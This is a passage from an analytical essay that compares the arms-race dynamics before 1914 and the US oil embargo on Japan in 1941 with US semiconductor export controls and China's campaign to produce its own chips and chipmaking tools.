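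Stevenson says the German law prompted France to return to three-year service. The French publicly justified the change as protection against a surprise attack on the frontier, but Stevenson found in confidential papers that it was also meant to prepare the army for a headlong offensive into Germany under a new war plan. A revival of French nationalism also made it easier to ask for sacrifices. France therefore had ambitions of its own, but without the German law its government would have struggled to persuade voters to accept another year of military service.

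It is less clear whether the German law provoked Russia's buildup. The Great Programme was to enlarge Russia's peacetime army by roughly 40 per cent, and it frightened German planners more than anything France did. Stevenson places it in the same sequence as the German and French laws but does not say that the German law caused it. Russia's parliament gave the programme final approval on 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination at Sarajevo, but a German general staff paper dated 4 July was already titled "The Growing Power of Russia".

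Germany's war plan is more closely connected to Russia's railways. Germany planned to attack France first with most of its army and fight Russia afterwards. France therefore needed Russian troops to reach the German border as early as possible, to force Germany to send men back east. In December 1913 France and Russia agreed on new railway lines that would bring the Russian army to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. The German laws of 1912 and 1913 enlarged the army to keep the attack on France workable as Germany's opponents grew stronger, but the plan for that attack gave France and Russia good reason to move their own armies faster.

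German leaders spoke of Russia's growth as if they had no part in it. Van Evera quotes Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, the chancellor, describing Russia as a country "which grows and grows". Bethmann wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Jagow later recalled that in May 1914 the army's chief of staff, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, had proposed provoking a war soon, while Germany could still win.

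Van Evera's evidence on Russian motives is mixed. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that if Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia, Germany would end up on the Black Sea with southern Russia at its mercy. But Russian leaders also encouraged Serbia to prepare for a future war of expansion against Austria-Hungary, and considered seizing the Turkish Straits before Germany could. Russia fits Glaser's category of a rival that is both greedy and insecure. German restraint might have eased Russia's fear without ending its ambition. But that ambition was aimed at Austria-Hungary and Turkey, and endangered Germany mainly because Germany was determined to defend its ally Austria-Hungary.

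### Germany's share in the danger of 1917

Russia would have been much stronger in 1917 than in 1909 under almost any German policy. Its recovery began after its defeat by Japan and was paid for by good harvests, so Germany did not cause most of the increase in Russian manpower. Germany was more responsible for how quickly those men would reach the front and which powers would fight beside them. Confidential French papers and the timing of the three-year law link the French army's expansion to Germany's actions, and the naval race links British hostility to them in much the same way.

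Germany's 1913 army law shows how little a buildup can gain once a rival responds. France added a third year of service, which kept another class of conscripts in its army, an increase similar in size to Germany's. Within a few years, Germany would have been little or no better off against France, the country it planned to attack first. The larger army would still have helped against Russia, which was growing stronger anyway, so the generals had reason to want more men. But they could have used those men defensively. Van Evera points out that machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railways had given defenders a very large advantage by 1914. If Germany had fortified its borders and given up the early attack on France, France would have had less reason to pay for faster Russian mobilization.

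The war itself provides some evidence that Germany exaggerated the danger. Germany held France and Britain in the west for four years while defeating Russia, which suggests that it could have defended itself against a stronger Russia than the one it fought. The evidence is not conclusive, because the war interrupted the Great Programme and Germany never faced the army its generals had expected Russia to have by 1917.

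### Japan's fleet and the American one

Japan gave up naval limits that had been rather favourable to it. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed it three tons of battleships for every five held by the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan withdrew from the treaty system, which ended in December 1936. In 1937 Japan began a large naval buildup in secret and invaded China proper.

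Van Evera reports that Japanese planners in 1941 expected the overall balance with the United States to change. They thought Japan had a chance of winning as long as it had at least half the American strength, because the United States would have to keep part of its fleet in the Atlantic and Japan would fight on the defensive.

| Date | Japanese strength for every 10 units of US strength |
|---|---|
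| Treaty limit for battleships, to 1936 | 6 |
| Late 1941 | 7 |
| 1943 | 5 |
| 1944 | 3 |

The treaty figure covers only battleships, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The comparison still suggests that Japan gave up a tolerable ratio for a slightly better one that would last about two years. The US had roughly ten times Japan's industrial power, so Japan could stay close only if the Americans chose not to build, and the treaties had given them one reason not to. In 1941 the US had 900,000 tons of warships under construction and Japan had 320,000.

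The dates only partly support the view that Japan's buildup provoked the American one. Congress authorised an expansion of about a fifth in May 1938, when Japan had abandoned the treaties and was fighting in China. The larger expansion, of about 70 per cent, came in July 1940, a month after France surrendered to Germany. Van Evera himself writes that the American response began in earnest only after the fall of France. American officials feared that Britain would fall too and leave Germany free to threaten the Atlantic, so it was Germany that set off the largest part of the buildup that Japan feared.

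Japan nevertheless affected how large a navy the Americans thought they needed. If Japan had been friendly, the United States could have moved much of its Pacific fleet to the Atlantic to meet a German threat. Instead it had to be strong in both oceans at once, and Americans called the programme of 1940 the "two-ocean navy". Congress acted that summer because of Germany, but Japan's conduct since 1937 helps explain why the order was so large.

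The rest of the buildup would plausibly have happened anyway. Once Germany dominated Europe, the United States would have built a larger navy even if Japan had kept to the treaties. Some of Japan's relative naval decline from seven to three would therefore have happened without Japanese provocation, though Japan would have had less reason to fear it had the two countries been on good terms.

### The moves that led to the oil embargo

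Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. The American government disapproved of the war in China from the start, but for four years it let the oil sales continue. It restricted other goods first, limiting exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap metal in July 1940. In September Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, a French colony, to cut a supply route to China, and the American government stopped the sale of all iron and steel scrap.

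On 27 September 1940 Japan signed a pact with Germany and Italy. Each promised to help the others if they were attacked by a country not yet in the war, by which they meant the United States. Japan's leaders hoped the prospect of a war in two oceans would keep the Americans out of Asia. Germany had once hoped its fleet would keep Britain neutral in much the same way. Both attempts backfired, and many Americans now saw Japan as part of the same danger as Hitler.

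In late July 1941 Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina. Their earlier occupation of the north had served the war in China, but the south offered airfields and harbours within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japanese funds on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt meant to end all oil sales. The officials who handled the frozen accounts would not release money for oil, so within weeks the freeze had become a full embargo.

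The timing is strong evidence that Japan provoked the American oil embargo. The United States had a motive to cut off the oil throughout the war in China, but it did not do so even after Japan's pact with Germany. It acted within days of Japan's move into southern Indochina. Some members of Roosevelt's cabinet had wanted an embargo since 1940, so another crisis might have brought one later. But Roosevelt had resisted them because he expected an embargo to lead Japan to invade the Dutch East Indies. He gave this reason publicly on 24 July 1941, two days before the freeze on Japanese assets.

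Japan went south partly to stop depending on its opponents for raw materials. An army plan of July 1940, quoted by Van Evera, called for a "self-sufficient economic sphere". In July 1941 the foreign minister said that Japan had to secure the materials of the South Seas to save its very life. The move south led those opponents to cut off Japan's supplies. This fits Van Evera's argument better than any other part of the German and Japanese windows.

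### How the embargo led to an attack

An embargo works as pressure if the target prefers conceding to any alternative. The American terms came to include withdrawal from Indochina and China. Japan's army had been fighting in China for four years and regarded withdrawal as a defeat. China has tried to replace imported chips with its own, but Japan could not do the same with oil. It had tried to make oil from coal, with poor results, so it could only concede, run down its stocks or seize oil from others.

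Japan's oil stocks would last two years at most. In October 1941 Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told a meeting of senior leaders that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. Every week of talks left less fuel for a war if the talks failed. Delay also looked dangerous because American reinforcements were due to reach the Philippines by early 1942, and because Japanese planners wanted to attack in winter, when they thought the Soviet Union could not take advantage by striking from the north.

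Van Evera shows how this hurried Japanese decision-making. In early September the leaders set 10 October as the deadline for choosing between peace and war. They missed it, but the hurry continued. On 23 October the army's chief of staff objected to spending even four or five days on further study. A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Prime Minister Hideki Tojo insisted on a decision within two days. At these meetings, the leaders seem never to have seriously discussed whether Japan could win a war against the United States and Britain.

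The haste also damaged the negotiations. Tojo's predecessor as prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, thought in mid-October that a compromise was possible, but Tojo, then war minister, opposed exploring one because it would take too long. He had also argued that the Americans would use any agreement to gain strength and then attack. Some American officials were trying to delay a conflict until their forces were stronger, which would hardly have reassured Tojo but meant that an American attack that winter was unlikely.

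A defender of the deterrence model would reply that the embargo only brought forward a war that Japan had already chosen. On the day war began in Europe in September 1939, the Japanese navy's vice-chief of staff called for an advance as far as the Bay of Bengal. The July 1940 plan, a year before the embargo, urged Japan to exploit Germany's victories, which had left French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost undefended. Japan had done nothing to create that window of opportunity. On this account, if America had kept selling oil, it would have supplied Japan's conquests without preventing them.

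The plans of 1939 and 1940 show that Japan wanted to expand southwards whatever the Americans did, but they are weaker evidence that it wanted to fight the United States. Before the oil embargo, Japanese hawks talked mostly about opportunities, and afterwards more about vulnerability. In November 1941 Tojo warned that Japan's ships would stop moving in two years and that the country would sink to the third rank. Even then, Nagano put the chance of an American attack at only about even if Japan waited, and the finance and foreign ministers thought war was avoidable and opposed it.

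Van Evera thinks the war might never have happened if the two sides had avoided it until the spring of 1942. By then a German victory, on which Japan's war plan depended, looked much less likely. If he is right, the embargo did harm by forcing Japan to decide during the few months when its position looked best and its future looked worst. More oil might have postponed the decision past that point. But it might also have helped Japan seize the Dutch East Indies first, and American officials could not have known in July 1941 how soon Germany's prospects would fade.

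## US chip controls and China's chip programme in order of events

China had a programme to build its own chip industry before the American chip controls, just as Japan had plans to expand southwards before the American oil embargo. The Chinese government set up its main chip fund in September 2014, three and a half years before the United States first cut off a large Chinese technology company. The two sides' later steps came closer together, so it is harder to tell which were responses to the other's.

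The table lists the main events. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence.

| Year | China | United States and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First round of the state chip fund, 138.7 billion yuan | |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025 | Four Chinese supercomputing organisations join the Entity List |
| 2018 | | Three-month ban on sales to ZTE |
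| 2019 | Second round of the fund, 204 billion yuan | Huawei joins the Entity List; the Netherlands lets a licence for EUV machines lapse |
| 2020 | New tax breaks for chipmakers | Controls on foreign-made chips for Huawei; SMIC joins the Entity List |
| 2022 | | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China |
| 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium | Japan and the Netherlands restrict equipment; the US widens its chip controls |
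| 2024 | Third round of the fund, 344 billion yuan | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment |
| 2025 | Pressure on chipmakers to buy Chinese machines | The US stops sales of the H20 chip, then allows them |
| 2026 | New Five-Year Plan | The US opens the way to H200 sales, then restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms |

### China's plans and money

China wanted a chip industry long before 2014, but its officials expected to build one with foreign help. Hu Qili, who had run the electronics ministry in the 1990s, pointed out in 2000 that South Korea's chip firms had grown rich by cooperating with the United States and Japan. He thought China would fail if it worked "behind closed doors". *Balancing the Ledger*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents his view as the traditional one among Chinese policymakers.

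The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, mostly buys stakes in chip companies instead of giving grants. In October 2023, for example, it invested $2 billion for a one-third stake in a memory chipmaker. Its first round came to 138.7 billion yuan, a little over $20 billion at the time.

In May 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, published Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country into advanced manufacturing. It set targets for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The 70 per cent target covered components and materials in general, though commentators often quote it as a target for chips. China is still far from self-sufficiency in chips. Ryu Yongwook, who studies the technology rivalry at the National University of Singapore, says in DW's *China's chip ambitions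 shake up global tech industry* (2026) that the current level is "nowhere near it".

The fund's second round closed at 204 billion yuan in October 2019, after the bans on ZTE and Huawei. Bloomberg had reported at the start of March 2018, six weeks before the ZTE ban, that the fund was seeking up to 200 billion yuan, so the bans don't seem to have changed the size of the round much, though they may have made investors keener.

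In August 2020 the State Council exempted makers of relatively advanced chips from corporate income tax for up to ten years. The exemption came three months after the United States cut Huawei off from foreign factories, but it was part of the third package of its kind, after those of 2000 and 2011. The third round of the Big Fund followed in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two rounds combined.

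Other public money is harder to count. CSIS reports that the government gave 190 listed chipmakers $1.8 billion in direct subsidies in 2022, and that Jiangsu province promised its chip firms $74 million a year. DW puts state spending since the 2022 controls at hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate is several times the size of the third round, so it would have to include substantial lending, tax relief and local investment.

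China's current targets are less public than the old ones. Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning Made in China 2025 after the Trump administration used it as evidence in the 2018 trade dispute. According to DW, the Five-Year Plan adopted in 2026 puts less emphasis on earlier goals of chip dominance and treats chips as one layer of a larger system that also includes AI models, cloud computing and applications. Officials have apparently still set a quota for chipmaking equipment, though the government has not published one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to show that at least half of their machines would be Chinese.

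### The bans on ZTE and Huawei

When the United States first cut off a large Chinese technology company, it did so as punishment for breaking sanctions. ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker in Shenzhen, had illegally shipped goods to Iran and North Korea, and in March 2017 it agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. According to the Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), ZTE then lied about disciplining the employees responsible, when it had paid them full bonuses. On 15 April 2018 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, barred ZTE from any transaction in goods under the bureau's jurisdiction. The department described this as a regulatory action unrelated to the trade dispute.

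ZTE depended on American chips and within weeks had stopped most of its operations. President Trump then announced that he and President Xi were working to get the company back into business, which made it less convincing that the ban was separate from trade policy. ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow (Commerce Department, 2018). The ban ended on 13 July (Thompson Hine, 2018). It had lasted three months, long enough to show every Chinese firm with American suppliers that it could be cut off too.

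The US Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei, a larger maker of phones and network equipment, to its Entity List on 16 May 2019, along with 68 affiliates outside the United States. Suppliers then needed a licence to provide them with anything subject to US export rules, and the government would normally refuse one. The grounds given in the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) again concerned Iran. Federal prosecutors had charged Huawei with 13 counts, including supplying Iran with American goods and services without a licence.

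After the listing, Huawei could still get advanced chips by designing them itself and having TSMC make them in Taiwan, because the finished chips contained too little American material to fall under US rules. On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its controls to such chips. Under the new rule (Federal Register 2020), a foreign factory needed a US licence to send Huawei a chip Huawei had designed if any essential machine in the factory derived from certain American technology or software. Practically every advanced factory has such machines. Factories could still ship chips already in production until 14 September.

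Huawei might have responded by buying chips designed by other firms. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to those chips if they were going into Huawei products, and added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the list. The bureau wrote in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) that it aimed to limit the use of American technology to design and make things abroad for firms that posed a security risk. In December it listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, because of alleged links to military suppliers. SMIC could expect to be refused equipment needed only for chips at 10 nanometres and below.

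### The controls of October 2022

Until 2022 the newer American restrictions mostly applied to named organisations. The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to the whole of China and covered both finished chips and the means of making them.

Exporters now needed a licence to send China any AI chip that exceeded a certain speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI models, met both conditions. Exporters also needed a licence for equipment going to any Chinese factory that made advanced memory, or processors at roughly 14 nanometres or below. From 12 October, American citizens, residents and companies needed permission to help such a factory, even if everything they supplied was foreign. The bureau would normally refuse licences, but it promised to consider applications case by case for factories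 in China owned by companies from the United States or many friendly countries.

The declared purpose of the US controls was military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own population. The Bureau cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that an ability to make advanced computing chips "indigenously within China" would be contrary to US national security.

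The reasons for the 2022 controls went well beyond those for the ZTE and Huawei bans. The United States had accused both companies of breaking American law, and each could, at least in principle, have avoided its ban by obeying the law. A Chinese chipmaker could escape the controls only by giving up on advanced chips. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies, rather than aim to stay a couple of generations ahead as it had before.

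CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* summarises Gregory Allen's analysis of the goals behind the rules. The US government wanted to deny China the best AI chips and the Western software and machines needed to make its own. It also wanted to stop China from building those machines by withholding their components. This last goal matters most for any claim that the controls backfired, because American officials had foreseen that China might try to replace the machines and had tried to prevent it.

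### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The United States alone could not deny China chipmaking equipment. American firms are strong in machines that etch, coat and inspect wafers, but ASML in the Netherlands makes the best lithography machines and Japanese firms make many of the others. If American firms had been the only ones to stop selling, Chinese factories would have bought some of the same tools from Japan, and the American firms would have lost revenue for little benefit.

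The Dutch had restricted exports of EUV machines to China earlier. A Chinese customer ordered one from ASML in 2018, and the Dutch government at first granted an export licence. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch let the licence lapse. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

Restricting immersion DUV machines took longer because ASML was already selling them to China in quantity. The US, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced immersion machines on 1 September. A year later the Dutch added older immersion models. Both governments cited the risk of military use.

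Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as a country of concern, CSIS notes, and their export control systems are narrower than the American one. Japan, for instance, had no equivalent of the Entity List. CSIS thinks the gaps are substantial, partly because Dutch and Japanese companies do not all share the American view of China.

The United States had some leverage over the Netherlands and Japan. Foreign machines often contain American parts, and ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. Washington could therefore have claimed the same authority over Dutch and Japanese equipment that it had already claimed over chips made in Taiwan for Huawei. In December 2024 it extended its authority to foreign-made equipment but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

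China benefited from the delay of almost eleven months between the American rules and the Dutch ones. CSIS describes Chinese chipmakers as going on a shopping spree for Dutch and Japanese machines before the restrictions took full effect. American suppliers also continued to receive licences, and one observer quoted by CSIS compared the licensing to handing out candy. The effects of the equipment controls on the Chinese industry should therefore appear well after October 2022.

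### The expansions of 2023 and 2024

Nvidia soon made versions of its two leading chips that it could keep selling to China. These versions, the A800 and H800, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600 or more, but were otherwise much the same. They did not need a licence because the rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits.

On 17 October 2023 the bureau announced new rules, effective a month later, that removed the data-exchange test, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Computing speed alone could now make a chip subject to licensing, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. The bureau also covered more types of equipment and extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's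 *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) states that the purpose was still to counter China's military modernisation, by making the 2022 controls more effective.

The December 2024 rules extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese, on the Entity List. The Commerce Department said it wanted to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips and build its own chip industry, again citing weapons and military AI.

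### The H20 and the H200

From 2025 the United States both tightened and loosened its controls. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, which was slow enough to fall outside the 2023 rules but had a lot of fast memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, because it might be used in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales.

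Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department administers the chip controls, defended the July decision by arguing that selling China chips that were not the best would keep its developers dependent on American technology. This is close to arguing that denying China chips pushes it to make its own.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which does about six times as many calculations per second as the H20, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the sales. Under a rule in force since 15 January 2026, the bureau reviews applications to export chips of this class case by case instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists some of the conditions. The exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient, an independent American laboratory must test the chips,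 and the seller must check who will use them, including remotely. Beijing has tried to limit its firms' reliance on such chips.

The controls had also become something to bargain with. On 29 September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which was meant to stop firms from using subsidiaries to evade the list. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which the United States could not easily replace. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its measure for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

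### Data centres abroad and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese AI company can use chips outside China, either by buying them through a subsidiary in Malaysia or by renting computing time from someone else's data centre there.

The Biden administration tried to address this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Its decision left some doubt about whether older restrictions on overseas subsidiaries still applied, and Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have used the uncertainty to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. The bureau did not settle the matter until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever located, had needed licences since November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced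 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips until 19 November 2026. Since then, a supplier has needed a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. The rule counts chips at linked sites together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading them out.

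Under the rule, data centres already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. The bureau will judge applications case by case, and it exempted the recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the bureau thinks chips sent there are especially likely to reach unauthorised users. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers from restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

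The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the data-centre control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that China could use rented computing power to train AI models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an export control. Four days after the rule took effect, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List. The Singapore firm was under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Commerce listed six other Southeast Asian firms along with Megaspeed.

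### What the dates establish

China's goal of making its own chips predates the American controls. The Big Fund came before every American step in the table. Made in China 2025 came three months after the United States listed four Chinese supercomputing organisations it suspected of helping nuclear weapons research, but Chinese officials had by then been drafting the plan for more than two years.

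It is less certain that China's goal stayed the same. The early plans aimed partly to make more chips at home with foreign machines and partly to do without foreign suppliers altogether. In practice, CSIS finds that until recently China put most of its money into manufacturing and assumed it would continue to have access to Western technology. The early plans, which date from 2014 and 2015, are good evidence that China would have built more chip factories even without US controls, but much weaker evidence that it would have tried to replace ASML.

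The size of the fund gives a rough check on whether the controls led China to spend more. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan. It was 344 billion, about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) more, which is a fairly small increase to attribute to five years of American restrictions. But one earlier interval is a poor guide to how large the third round would have been without the controls, and the fund is only part of China's spending. The controls may also have changed which companies received the money.

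Some of the American steps were themselves responses to China. In issuing the 2022 rules, the United States cited China's AI ambitions and its policy of using civilian technology for military purposes, and several later rules closed gaps that Chinese buyers or their suppliers had found. Each government can therefore describe its measures as responses to the other's, as European governments could before 1914.

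The dates are least useful for understanding how Chinese companies responded. The government had wanted them to buy Chinese chips and chipmaking machines since at least 2015, but firms that could get better ones from abroad had little commercial reason to do so. The ZTE ban gave them a reason, because they might now lose a foreign supplier suddenly. Evidence of whether they acted on it would come from their orders and from how quickly their Chinese suppliers improved once they had customers.

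## The case that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

People who think the US controls backfired argue that they overcame Chinese firms' reluctance to buy Chinese chips and chipmaking machines, an old problem for Beijing. After the bans, a Chinese machine became the safer purchase, even if it was worse.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls may be doing what decades of promotion by Chinese planners could not. Paul Triolo, an analyst who advises companies on China, thinks the American strategy of squeezing China at its chokepoints, the goods it could not make for itself, has already failed (*Innovation under Pressure*, American Affairs, 2026). *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report with a similar conclusion.

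Supporters of this view accept that China's plans and money came before the controls, but argue that willing customers came only afterward. Those customers' orders gave Chinese toolmakers revenue and experience in active factories, and attracted engineers and investors. The government and Huawei could also push rival firms to work together.

### Customers for Chinese machines

A chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps over two or three months, and one unreliable machine can ruin all the earlier work. A manager who saves a fifth on the price of an etching machine may lose far more in spoiled wafers. In 2018 the state-run Science and Technology Daily published a series on 35 technologies that China imported. According to *Summary of Chokepoints*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the articles attributed much of this dependence to Chinese companies, which trusted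 foreign suppliers and avoided untested domestic ones.

YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, began to change its suppliers before the United States had cut off any of its supplies. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* cites a Nikkei Asia report from May 2021 that more than 800 YMTC employees had spent two years working full-time to remove American equipment. They must have started around 2019, the year the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. The United States did not add YMTC itself to the list until December 2022.

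After that, Triolo writes, YMTC could no longer play American and Japanese suppliers off against each other and had to manage with machines from Naura and AMEC, the two leading Chinese makers of etching equipment. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang 2026) reports that the company now plans to buy up to 70 per cent of the machines for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, a much larger share than in its existing factories. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li 2026) adds that YMTC's advanced memory still depends on foreign equipment. Triolo had reported in February that YMTC's third factory would use only Chinese equipment, which now looks doubtful.

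Some of this buying is due to the government's 50 per cent quota for Chinese machines in new capacity. Triolo finds that officials apply the quota mainly to memory and older chips, and give factories making advanced processors considerable leeway. The American controls mostly don't cover equipment for older chips, so factories making those chips usually buy Chinese machines because of the quota or because they fear a future ban. A defender of the backfire argument can reply that the quota would have been reckless in 2020, when few Chinese machines had been proven in production. That seems right, but it makes the controls only an indirect cause of those purchases.

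The market for AI chips shows more directly how denying Chinese companies foreign chips creates customers for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese AI companies that can buy from Nvidia generally want to, and a widely repeated report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would spend 40 billion yuan on Huawei's AI chips in 2026 turned out to be false. According to CSIS, after the United States agreed to sell the H200, Chinese officials encouraged firms to avoid it "unless absolutely necessary" and planned a cap on imports. They would have had less reason to do so if the H200 had not threatened Huawei's sales.

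### Revenue and practice for the suppliers

A toolmaker learns more about a machine when a customer runs it day and night than from testing it in its own laboratory. Small faults show up as patterns of defects across thousands of wafers. The factory's engineers trace the defects to their source, and the toolmaker changes a part or the software and tries again. A supplier without customers gets none of this information, which makes it harder to win any.

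The controls broke this circle for Naura and AMEC by removing the American firms that chipmakers would otherwise have turned to first. AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024, and Naura reports about 3,000. An industry insider described the process to Triolo as the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". Triolo thinks both companies have moved from copying foreign machines to improving their own. He also expects experience from memory factories, where production is somewhat easier, to carry over to processors.

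Sales figures fit this account. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, examined the accounts of ten listed Chinese toolmakers for the first half of 2026. Nine had increased revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent in a year. But most of them did not earn higher margins, and the two largest increases in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment. Low margins leave less money for research, so these firms may depend on the state and the stock market for longer than one would expect from their sales.

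Foreign suppliers are also losing business in a market that has stopped growing. China spent $49.3 billion on chip equipment in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. In an article on the doubling of China's localization rate, the Chinese industry site Xinzhixun (2026) cites a Nikkei report that sales to China by Japan's five big equipment makers fell 12 per cent in the financial year to March 2026, their first decline. The article also gives estimates by the research firm MIR of Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment spending.

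| Type of equipment | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All front-end equipment, which makes circuits on the wafer | 10% | 21% |
| Etching machines | 10% | 37% |
| Cleaning machines | 23% | 30% |
| Back-end equipment, which packages and tests chips | 19% | 36% |

Chinese toolmakers gained much more market share in etching machines than in cleaning machines. This is what one would expect if the controls had opened the market, since American firms had been strong in etching while a Japanese firm led in cleaning. But the Chinese share of spending on back-end equipment also nearly doubled, which is harder to explain this way because the controls mostly concern front-end machines. State support and lower prices were presumably helping Chinese toolmakers in both front-end and back-end equipment.

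### Huawei and the state as organisers

Until 2020 Huawei had little reason to build a Chinese chip industry. It designed some of the best phone processors in the world, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. That year's controls ended this arrangement. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5 per cent in 2021, and in early 2023 it expected to sell 30 million phones that year, down from the 240 million it sold in 2019.

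Huawei turned to SMIC. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines. The chip was a real advance, but SMIC had been working on the process since early 2020, well before the China-wide equipment controls. Still, Huawei had been TSMC's second major phone customer, and the United States had made it SMIC's most important one.

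In its paper on Huawei, CSIS reports that in March 2023 the Chinese government put Huawei, SMIC, AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, with Huawei effectively leading it. According to Triolo, Huawei's network now includes about 2,000 companies across the supply chain, and some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees the effort with China's main planning agency.

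Lithography is an example of what such coordination can change. For years the government relied on one company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which delivered its first machine for 28-nanometre chips about three years late. Planners have since divided the work. Yuliangsheng, half owned by the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, develops immersion DUV machines and has been testing one at SMIC. SMEE still handles the simpler machines, and a spin-off makes those used in packaging.

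Chinese toolmakers also got their first shared standard for managing quality in November 2026, and Naura led the work on it, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness*. Until then they had used general manufacturing standards. A chipmaker that trusts a common standard can spend less time checking each new supplier, though it will take a while to find out whether chipmakers trust this one.

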